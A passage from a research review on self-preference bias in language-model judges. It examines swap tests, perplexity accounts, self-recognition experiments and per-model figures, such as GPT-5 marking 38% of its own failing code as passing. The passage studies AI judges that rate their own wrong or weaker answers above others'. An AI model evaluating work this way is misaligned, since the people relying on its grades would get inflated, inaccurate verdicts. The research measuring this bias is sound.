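|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

This judge votes for its own wrong answers half the time, but only 5 percentage points of that are specific to its own answers. With three questions, the t statistic is about 1.4, too low to rule out chance.

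Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. The table averages their results over judges, giving each judge equal weight. The extra support is the mean of Δ in percentage points. For the news summaries, this mean covers two judges on two datasets.

| Task | Judges | Vote for own worse answer (%) | Extra support (points) | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
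| Maths (MATH500) | 11 | 39 | 2.0 | 2 of 11 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 11 | 33 | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 49 | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 33 | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 32 | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 35 | 11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| News summaries | 2 | 48 | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

On AlpacaEval, the test reverses the order of the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which had by far the highest DBG score, showed no self-preference. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the same opponent as before, it voted for its own worse answers 49.8% of the time, but it voted for other models' worse answers just as often. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions voted for their own worse answers less than 25% of the time, but 9 and 12 percentage points of that were specific to their own answers. Gemma-2-9B had the largest such excess on this dataset, at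 more than 20 points.

Larger judges also favoured their own wrong answers more on the knowledge questions. The extra support was 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 19 for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with −13 for Llama-3.2-3B. In maths, seven of the eleven judges gave their own wrong answers no extra support, but Qwen2.5-72B gave its own 20 points, based on only 20 questions.

The preference that remains in this test may be for the judge's answer rather than its own text. If the judge answered B to a multiple-choice question and still rates B as correct, it will favour its own response over one that answered C, whatever the wording. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's. On average across maths, knowledge and code, Llama-3.3-70B still gave its own answers 13 points of extra support, Qwen2.5-32B 12 and Qwen2.5-72B 8. The other eight judges gave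 none. Agreement about the final answer therefore doesn't fully explain the preference in these three judges.

Two answers can also both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. This matters most for the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own losing summaries about 20 points less support than those by other models. Panickssery and colleagues had reported self-preference on this task. The judges may be biased against their own summaries, but the other models' summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better. GPT-5.2 decided which summaries were worse, so its errors could also affect the result.

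The swap also makes the benefit of reasoning before the verdict less clear. On the knowledge questions, four of the five judges gave a larger share of votes to their own wrong answers when they reasoned first, but the extra support fell for all five. In maths, the extra support rose for three of the five, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it went from −3 to 18 points. The runs with and without reasoning used different numbers of questions, so some of these changes may come from the questions rather than the reasoning.

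### What the 89.6% figure measures

Roytburg and colleagues' best-known result is that their test removes 89.6% of self-preference. This means that judges voted for other models' wrong answers about nine-tenths as often as for their own. For each combination of judge and dataset, they divide the judge's average vote for other models' wrong answers by its average vote for its own wrong answers, which gives 0.45/0.50, or 90%, in the worked example. The 89.6% is the plain average of these percentages over 50 combinations, leaving out the four for news summaries. Including those would raise it to about 93.5%.

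*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes its 89.6% figure both as a possible reduction in measurement error and as the share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. On the paper's conference page, the abstract refers to 89.6% of "total self-preference probability mass", while the plain-language summary describes true self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The summary is wrong, because the figure doesn't count instances. By count, 28 of the 54 results remained statistically significant, so about half did not.

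The average also masks large differences between judges. A judge that votes for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own has a figure above 100%. On the knowledge questions, Llama-3.2-3B's figure is 167%, which offsets the figures of judges that clearly prefer their own answers, such as Llama-3.3-70B at 64%.

### Why judges do worst on questions they failed

To see that its own answer is wrong, a judge usually needs the knowledge or calculation it lacked when writing it. The questions a judge failed are therefore also the ones it is least able to mark, and its verdict on them may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, their four judges named a different winner in 55% of pairs. A judge that always chooses the first answer picks its own exactly 50% of the time over both orders, so its harmful rate can be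 50% without any self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues measured this uncertainty as the entropy of the judges' votes. In 41 of 56 experiments, entropy was higher on questions the judge had answered incorrectly than on those it had answered correctly. On the questions it got wrong, entropy was similar whether the judge was assessing its own wrong answer or another model's, with a correlation of 0.85 across judges and datasets. They take this as further evidence that uncertainty explains much of the reported bias.

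This is weaker evidence than the swap test, because entropy does not depend on which answer the judge favours. A judge that gives its own wrong answer a 70% vote and another model's wrong answer a 30% vote has an entropy of 0.88 bits in both cases, despite a strong self-preference.

### How much remains, and in which judges

For the models in these tests, the preference specific to a judge's own answers averages between 2 and 7 points on maths, code and knowledge questions that the judge failed. It is higher in some of the larger Qwen and Llama models. It affects the overall win rate much less, because strong models fail fewer questions. If a judge's answer is worse in 5% of comparisons, a 20-point preference for it in those cases raises the judge's overall win rate by only 1 point.

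These models date from 2024 or earlier, except Llama 4 Scout, which had 6.5 points of extra support on reading comprehension. Ansari and colleagues' medical study tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The study subtracts the rank a model gives its own answer from the average rank the seven outside judges give it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did, where the largest possible gap is seven.

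| Judge | Own answer ranked higher by (places) | Own answers above competitors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8 |

Part of the 1.22-place gap comes from the outside judges' bias towards their own answers. When an outside judge moves its own answer up a list of eight, it pushes the other seven down by an average of one-seventh as much. Allowing for this, judges placed their own answers about 1.07 places higher than a neutral ranking would.

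Removing the grading criteria hardly changed the effect, and showing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Results differed between scores and ranks. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but it ranked them more than two places higher. This is possible because a strict judge can give its own answer a low score and still score the others lower.

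*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, another recent paper, found no significant self-preference overall after controlling for quality, although its ten judges differed a lot from one another. Each judge rated selections made by itself and by other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too.

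The medical result is therefore the best evidence that current models still favour their own answers, but it doesn't show that the preference is harmful. A judge may apply the same criteria when it writes medical answers as when it grades them, and those criteria could be better than the other judges'. Doctors' blinded ratings of the answers could help settle this, but they were still incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published.

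## Does low perplexity explain why judges favour their own text?

Researchers have used several methods to test the second link of the perplexity account, which is that judges rate predictable text higher than other text of equal quality. To explain self-preference, this effect must also be large enough to produce the preference judges still show for their own text when quality is equal.

### Predictable text and inflated scores

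Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) that models scoring summaries preferred those with lower perplexity, and called this preference "familiarity bias". In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues put model and human scores on the same scale and subtracted the human score for each text from the model's. They calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log probability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more probable a text is, the more the model overrates it relative to humans, and 0 would mean no relation.

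The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama-2-13B when they scored sentences written from structured data, and 0.43 and 0.21 when they scored grammar corrections. OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities for GPT-3.5, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's instead. They also used the log probability of the whole text, which tends to be higher for short texts, so some of the correlation may come from length.

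On the sentences written from data, GPT-3.5's bias was stronger for relevance (0.43) than for fluency (0.26). This makes sense, because fluent text should be more probable, while a sentence can be probable and still report the wrong facts. Adding eight badly misjudged examples and their human scores to the prompt cut Llama's overall correlation on this task from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32. Ohi and colleagues suggested that the bias might explain self-preference, but left that question for later work.

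### GPT-4's bias score

Wataoka and colleagues ran that test with 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The eight judges, each of which had written some of the answers, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six small open models from 2023.

They took their measure of bias from research on fairness in classifiers. Under a standard called equal opportunity, a hiring program should accept qualified applicants at the same rate in every group. Here the "qualified" answers are the ones people preferred, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers:

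bias = P(judge picks its own | people preferred its own) − P(judge picks the other | people preferred the other)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 (0.945). They preferred the other model's answer in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (0.425). The difference between these two rates is 0.520, by far the highest score of the eight models. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also favoured their own answers, while the other five scored near zero, three of them slightly below.

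Errors in the human votes can produce a high score without any bias. Suppose a judge's answers are really better in 95% of comparisons, and each voter picks the worse answer 10% of the time. Two such voters would agree 82% of the time, close to the rate that Zheng and colleagues found among people. In 1,000 comparisons, the voters would prefer the judge's answer 860 times and the other answer 140 times, but in 95 of those 140 the judge's answer would really be better. A judge that was always right would agree with the voters in 855 of the 860 cases and 45 of the 140. Its bias score would be 0.99 − 0.32, or 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4's 0.520. GPT-4 may still have been biased, but its score doesn't prove it.

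### Equal perplexity, different authors

To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues then measured the perplexity of both answers under the judge, given the user's question, and sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. In each bin, they calculated how often the judge chose the first answer and how often the human voters did. If people preferred predictable answers as much as the judge did, those answers might simply be better.

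OpenAI's models don't provide the probabilities this requires, which left six judges. Four of them (both Vicuna models, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. A figure caption lists dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b as having no clear tendency to favour predictable answers. Newer judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families also reacted to perplexity more than people did. These newer judges had written none of the answers, so their results support a general preference for predictable text but provide no evidence about self-preference.

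Wataoka and colleagues tested whether authorship itself mattered by comparing pairs of answers that included the judge's own with pairs that didn't. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge's own answer won about as often as another model's, except with dolly and stablelm. They concluded that perplexity is the essence of the bias.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers didn't change any answer's perplexity, so something else about predictable answers could have raised their ratings. The comparison by authorship also doesn't adjust for quality. If a weak model's own answers are worse than other answers of the same perplexity, and it gives both the same win rate, it is favouring its own.

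Two of the judges also don't fit the perplexity account. Both oasst-pythia-12b and Vicuna-7b assigned lower perplexity to their own answers and favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, so on this account they should have preferred their own answers. But oasst-pythia-12b's self-preference score was slightly negative, and Vicuna-7b's was near zero. The difference in perplexity may have been too small to matter, or faults in their answers may have offset its effect.

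The perplexity analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the highest self-preference score. Its disagreements with human voters often concerned style. In one example, the prompt asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its answer by stating that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5-Turbo just gave the list. People preferred the list, but GPT-4 rated its own answer higher. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may reward answers that follow the models' own policies, which is a different explanation from perplexity.

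### Newer judges and yes/no criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested twelve newer judges on criteria with yes/no answers. For objective criteria, they used 541 prompts from IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each of the 5,685 tests for these problems was a criterion, and the judge read the code and predicted whether it would pass. For subjective criteria, they used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and took the majority vote of five large judges as the reference.

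The measure covers only criteria that an answer fails. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers by the average rate at which it wrongly passes answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's code failed 337 LiveCodeBench tests, and GPT-5 as judge marked 128 of them (38.0%) as passed. Its average rate for code by the ten unrelated models was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20.

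The table shows six of the twelve judges. The two percentages are for LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Own failures passed (%) | Others' failures passed (%) | LiveCodeBench ratio | IFEval ratio | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8 | 13.0 | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
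| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

On IFEval, all twelve ratios lie between 0.98 and 1.47. GPT-5's is the highest, but it is based on only 32 failed criteria, 7 of which GPT-5 marked as passed, and could easily be due to chance.

The ratio makes accurate judges look more biased because they seldom pass other models' failures, which makes the divisor small. GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 4B both passed their own failures about 16 percentage points more often than other models' failures, but their ratios are 5.97 and 2.21. The effect on GPT-5's overall score is also modest. Its 128 false passes add about 2.3 percentage points to the share of tests on which it marks its own code as passing, compared with an average of 0.4 points for the unrelated models.

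GPT-5's few failures might also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared it with one similar model at a time, using only tests that both models' code had failed. The ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used 209 to 247 tests. Difficulty could explain part of the original ratio, but a large preference remains.

To test the perplexity account, the study sorted all the answers into quarters by their perplexity under each judge and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. This was possible only for the nine judges with open weights, which excludes GPT-5 and both Claude models. Few of a judge's own answers fell outside its lowest-perplexity quarter, so only the results for that quarter are reliable. The last column is the unweighted average of the nine judges' ratios on all answers. It is only a rough comparison,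 because the study combined the judges' results differently.

| Benchmark | Ratio in the most predictable quarter | Average ratio on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.11 |

If perplexity explained all self-preference, the ratio should be 1 among equally predictable answers. On LiveCodeBench, it was still 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. But a quarter of all answers is a wide enough group that the judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable in it. On HealthBench, these nine judges had almost no self-preference on average, so the ratio of 1.03 hardly tests this explanation. The IFEval result would fit it, but the preference there was small to begin with.

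Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they claimed and 0.72 for those they didn't. The difference was much smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). Recognition could be causing the preference. But a judge could also claim code because it thinks the code is correct, in which case the same mistaken belief would produce both the claim and the false pass.

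Low perplexity also doesn't easily explain why some judges underrate themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 judges favoured their own, 9 favoured other models' and 3 were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. If a judge's own text is usually the most predictable to it, and judges rate predictable text higher, far more than 8 should have favoured themselves.

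### Model families and languages

The best evidence for the perplexity account comes from Awuni and colleagues, whose judges saw answers by other models in their family but never their own answers. Text from the judge's family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. With length and measured quality held constant, belonging to the same family raised the odds of the judge's support by about 35%. Also holding the text's predictability constant reduced that increase to about 12% (the regression coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116).

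The regression doesn't show that perplexity causes 61% of the preference, because coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a variable is added, even if that variable isn't part of the cause. A shared style could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, and the regression would then attribute some of the style's effect to perplexity. The measurement also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. Even so, perplexity strongly predicted the judges' votes, and a smaller preference for their own families remained after accounting for it.

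Comparing languages is another way to separate predictability from other kinds of familiarity. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to each multiple-choice question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. Most judges favoured English answers to English questions, despite instructions to ignore the language.

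The dataset's answers might be improbable just because the judge would phrase them differently. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues let the judge answer each question freely, had GPT-4.1 put the dataset's answers into that phrasing, and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging, higher perplexity went with less support, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explains about 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

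At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B favoured an English answer more over a Chinese answer than over another English one. Adding language to a regression improved its predictions most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

Zhou and colleagues point out that errors in their perplexity measurements would exaggerate the effect of language. A model may also split a Yoruba sentence into many more tokens than an English one, which makes the two sentences' perplexities hard to compare. None of the answers in the study were written by the judges themselves, so it doesn't test self-preference directly. But it shows that a judge can have a bias that looks like a preference for familiar text, even though perplexity only partly explains it.

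### What happens when the wording changes

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) changed the answers instead of only measuring correlations. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each choice. Mahbub and Feng analysed only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, the competing answer was right, and the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

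In one test, judges chose their own wrong answer less often after a separate model replaced two words in that answer with synonyms. Mistral-Small-24B picked the right answer in 33.5% of these cases, up from 26.8%, and Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air improved by about 3 points each. Human raters compared 500 answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality. The same kind of change had less effect on the judges' choices when it was made to another model's answer.

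Mahbub and Feng attribute this to recognition, because the judges also became worse at picking out their own answers. The result fits the perplexity account just as well, because replacing words tends to lower the probability of a model's own text more than that of other text, as in DetectGPT. DeepSeek-V3's results also fit a general penalty for less predictable wording. The model rejected its own wrong answers more often after words were replaced, but its accuracy fell by 2.8 points when the test included cases where its own answer was right.

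In another test, each judge paraphrased the competing answer, so both answers were in its own words. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often, even though the paraphrase should have made the competing answer more predictable to them and weakened their preference for their own. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles matched, the judges chose the answer they agreed with.

This is the clearest evidence that perplexity isn't the whole explanation, but it has two gaps. Mahbub and Feng didn't measure perplexity, so they can't say how much more predictable the paraphrases were. The human raters checked the synonyms but not the paraphrases, and a judge may have weakened arguments it disagreed with when paraphrasing them.

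A further test separated a judge's wording from its choice of answer. It paired the competing model's correct choice with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with a reason written by the competing model. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, and the two weaker ones became less likely. The stronger judges may have been responding to familiar wording, or they may have written better reasons than the competing models.

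Changing the style of code had a similar effect to changing words. A separate model rewrote faulty programs by two Llama judges so that they looked different but gave the same output on every test. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rewriting raised the share of cases in which it chose the correct program from 23% to 55%. But its ability to pick out its own program hardly changed, at 14% before and after. So at least in this case, the rewriting didn't work by making the judge worse at recognising its own programs.

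These tests also measure more than self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues tested three judges on the same reading questions, and only one significantly favoured its own wrong answers. Rewording may have helped the other two with a general difficulty in spotting wrong answers.

### Other explanations for self-preference

**Shared style.** Post-training teaches a model to produce certain features, such as lists, caveats or a particular tone, and the model may reward the same features when it judges. Style is distinct from perplexity, because two answers can share a style even when the wording of one is much less predictable. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen and colleagues, identifies both an answer's style and the judge's post-training data as influences on self-preference. Ansari and colleagues suggest that shared style, or a preference for certain kinds of evidence, could explain why medical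 judges rank their own answers higher.

Awuni and colleagues tried to measure shared style by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and general style, then comparing the lists. Similarity didn't predict the judges' votes, but the measure may miss the features that matter most here, such as formatting and hedging.

A model might also favour its own text because the same tastes in content guide its writing and its judging. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested this by having ten models select sentences instead of writing them. Each model chose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences describing elements of a story, and did so 30 times. Their choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet without labels showing who had made each selection, the models didn't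 significantly favour their own over others of equal quality.

This result is better evidence against shared taste in content than against familiarity. The paper treats it as evidence against familiarity because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it, but that inference is too strong. The researchers didn't measure perplexity, and they shuffled the sentences before each rating. A model that tends to choose certain sentences doesn't necessarily find a shuffled list of them more probable. The result also leaves open whether the preference depends on wording.

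A judge that checks answers by solving the task again may repeat its earlier error, and so favour its own answer without recognising the text or finding it predictable. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly and later judges that answer against a competing model's correct one. When it solves the question again, it reaches the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the correct answer 20% of the time, and a third answer 10% of the time. If it chooses whichever answer matches its new solution, and guesses when neither does, it will choose its own wrong answer 75% of the time.

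The LiveCodeBench results fit this explanation well. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code may misread it again when it predicts the test results. Related models may also make the same mistakes. GPT-5 wrongly passed GPT-oss-120B's failing code about 12 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5 than towards itself, with ratios of 8.95 and 5.97. If the leniency came from recognising its own text, GPT-oss-120B should have been more lenient towards itself. Perplexity could still explain the result if GPT-5's code was especially predictable to GPT-oss-120B, but Pombal and colleagues don't report that comparison.

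Shared mistakes can't fully explain why judges favour their own text. Replacing two words with synonyms reduced the preference, even though it left the mistake in place. Three large judges in the study by Roytburg and colleagues also favoured their own answers over other answers with the same mistake.

Judges may favour text because they identify it as their own. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, judges' wrong preferences for their own answers correlated with their claims to have written them, at 0.63. In experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, which the next section examines, fine-tuning a model to recognise its own text also strengthened its self-preference. A model could use low perplexity as a clue to authorship, so both explanations could be true.

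Judges may favour predictable text because it is better. Spelling mistakes, unclear sentences and irrelevant remarks all make a text less predictable, and a good judge should mark them down. Comparing judges with human voters helps test this explanation, but people make mistakes and may miss real strengths. Adding human verdicts to the regression by Awuni and colleagues didn't reduce the preference for the judge's own model family, which makes quality an unlikely explanation there. However, their two human annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

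### An experiment that could separate them

Awuni and colleagues say a direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. None of the studies above both did this and measured perplexity.

Such an experiment could start with questions that have known answers. A separate model would rewrite each answer from the judge and from other models in many ways, without changing its conclusion or reasoning. The researchers would measure each version's perplexity under the judge, given the full grading prompt, and keep only versions that human raters considered equally good. They could then compare versions that differ in either perplexity or style, but not both. In a separate condition, they would show the judge the correct answer before it gave its verdict.

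The table shows what each explanation predicts about the judge's preference for its own answer if that explanation is the only cause. It leaves out the possibility that the judge's answer is actually better, because the raters would have ruled that out.

| Explanation | Own answer made less predictable, same style | Own answer given another style, same perplexity | Judge sees the correct answer |
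|---|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | Falls | Stays | Stays, if the perplexity gap does |
| Shared style | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Shared mistakes | Stays | Stays | Falls sharply |
| Recognition | Falls only if the judge stops identifying the answer as its own | Falls only if the judge stops identifying the answer as its own | Stays |

More than one of these causes may operate at once, so the size of each change matters more than whether a change occurs. The researchers would also need to use a separate conversation to ask the judge which answers it had written, because asking in the same conversation could influence its verdict.

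Researchers could also leave the answers alone and train the judge further on another model's text. This would make the text more predictable to the judge with no risk of altering the answers' quality. If perplexity drives the preference, the judge should start to favour the other model's answers too. The training would probably also change the judge's own style, so researchers would still need the reworded answers to separate perplexity from shared style. Comparing the judge with a second copy, trained for just as long on unrelated text, would show how much of the change came from further training in general.

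## Can models say which text they wrote, and do they use perplexity to do it?

A model that reads its own answer in a new conversation has no memory of writing it, so it can only infer the author from the words. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' cognitive abilities, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution". Low perplexity would be one clue that the model wrote the text. If models rely on that clue, self-recognition is part of the perplexity explanation rather than an alternative to it.

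### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery and colleagues argued in 2024 that models can recognise their own text, based on tests with 2,000 news articles from two collections. XSUM pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised the articles at temperature 0. In the paired test, a model was given an article and two summaries and picked the one it had written. In response to a separate prompt, it picked the one it preferred. The score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair. In the single test, the model was given one summary and answered yes or no to whether it had written it.

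When shown pairs of summaries, GPT-4 recognised its own with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had average scores close to 0.5. All three found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own. They did worse when shown one summary at a time. GPT-4 denied writing almost all of them, giving "yes" an average probability of 0.04 for its own summaries, 0.01 for human ones and 0.20 for Llama 2's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 claimed to have written most summaries, regardless of who wrote them.

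The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles. As controls, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores.

| Training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
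| Own summary, on XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Own summary, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Longer summary, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| More vowels, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries also made it prefer them, even on articles from the collection not used in training. Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference. They point out that the control models show the same linear relationship between recognition and preference.

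The control rows also suggest a simpler explanation. Training on length teaches a model nothing about authorship, yet it pushed both CNN/DailyMail scores down to nearly the same value. All these tasks use almost identical prompts that ask for "1" or "2", so a model trained to pick the longer summary may have kept picking it whatever the question. Likewise, a model trained to pick its own summary may have kept doing so when asked which one it preferred. The two scores would then match even if recognition had no effect on the model's judgement of quality.

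Llama 2's average scores after recognition training never exceeded 0.80, although the paper reports that both models passed 90% accuracy after training. After training on 500 XSUM articles, Llama 2 scored 0.45 on XSUM, lower than before.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, repeated the training with newer models and then tested them on a different task, ranking many models' answers to 805 instructions. After training on paired recognition, GPT-OSS-20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. After the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B to label Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher.

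A judge trained to pick out one author's text can come to favour that author, even in a new format. This fits the idea that the judge prefers a text because it believes that author wrote it. But the training could also have taught the judge to choose a certain style, and the effect was largest when the training format was closest to the judging task.

Panickssery and colleagues also tried labelling the summaries, which needs no training. After each summary they added a note naming its author, and in some runs they swapped the names. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Swapping the names made almost no difference to Llama 2's preference on either dataset.

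Like other experiments with labels, this one doesn't show that judges can work out the author from the text. It also doesn't rule out the reverse effect, in which a model says it wrote a summary because it prefers that summary. Before any training, GPT-3.5 tended to say it had written the XSUM summaries it preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

### Llama-3-8B and the perplexity clue

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, tested whether a model uses perplexity to recognise its own text. Besides the news summaries, they used the Dolly collection, which has summaries and extracts based on Wikipedia articles, and the SAD collection, which has continuations of passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act.

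When shown pairs of texts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could at first tell its own text from human text in all four collections, and from other models' text in all but SAD. But its texts were usually longer, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could barely, if at all, tell its own text from that of other post-trained models. It could still tell its own text from human text, though usually less well. On Dolly it did better after trimming, because the human texts there had been longer than its own.

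Length can be a fair clue, since a tendency to write long answers is part of a model's style. The base version of the model also distinguished texts by length, but it labelled the longer ones as someone else's. It still failed to recognise its own text when the lengths were equalised. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the post-trained model learned during post-training what its own writing looks like. That is plausible, but a base model also hasn't been trained to answer questions about itself, so it might fail even if it had the relevant information.

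The table compares Llama's text with human text, and guessing would score 50% throughout. The second column shows how often Llama's text had the lower perplexity in a pair, which is the score a model would get by always picking the lower-perplexity text as its own. The other columns show how often, in the single test, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human text. "Source" means the article or opening passage, together with the writing instructions.

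| Collection | Own text more predictable (%) | Post-trained, source shown (%) | Post-trained, source hidden (%) | Base model, source shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 80 | 57.2 | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| XSUM | 54 | 61.0 | 40.6 | 50.3 |
| Dolly | 64 | 52.3 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| SAD | 99 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 48.5 |

Except on XSUM, the model would have done much better by relying on perplexity. On SAD it would almost never have been wrong.

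For each pair of texts, the researchers also divided the perplexity of the model's own text by that of the other text, and compared this ratio with how strongly the model claimed its own. If the model relied on low perplexity to recognise its own text, the correlation should be negative. It was positive in 16 of the 18 combinations of collection and rival author, though never higher than 0.16. If anything, the model claimed its own text very slightly more strongly when that text was less predictable.

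This is good evidence that Llama-3-8B-Instruct doesn't simply pick the text with the lower perplexity as its own. It fits G.'s finding that a larger Llama model labelled famous passages as not its own even though it assigned them high probability. The test covers only one small model from 2024, and it doesn't cover subtler uses of probability, such as comparing a text's surprisal with its expected value under the model, or using a likelihood ratio between two authors.

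### An internal direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the model's judgement of authorship in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. They took 290 pairs in which the model had correctly identified both its own text and the human one. They subtracted the average activations for the human text from those for the model's own text, which gave a single direction in the space of activations.

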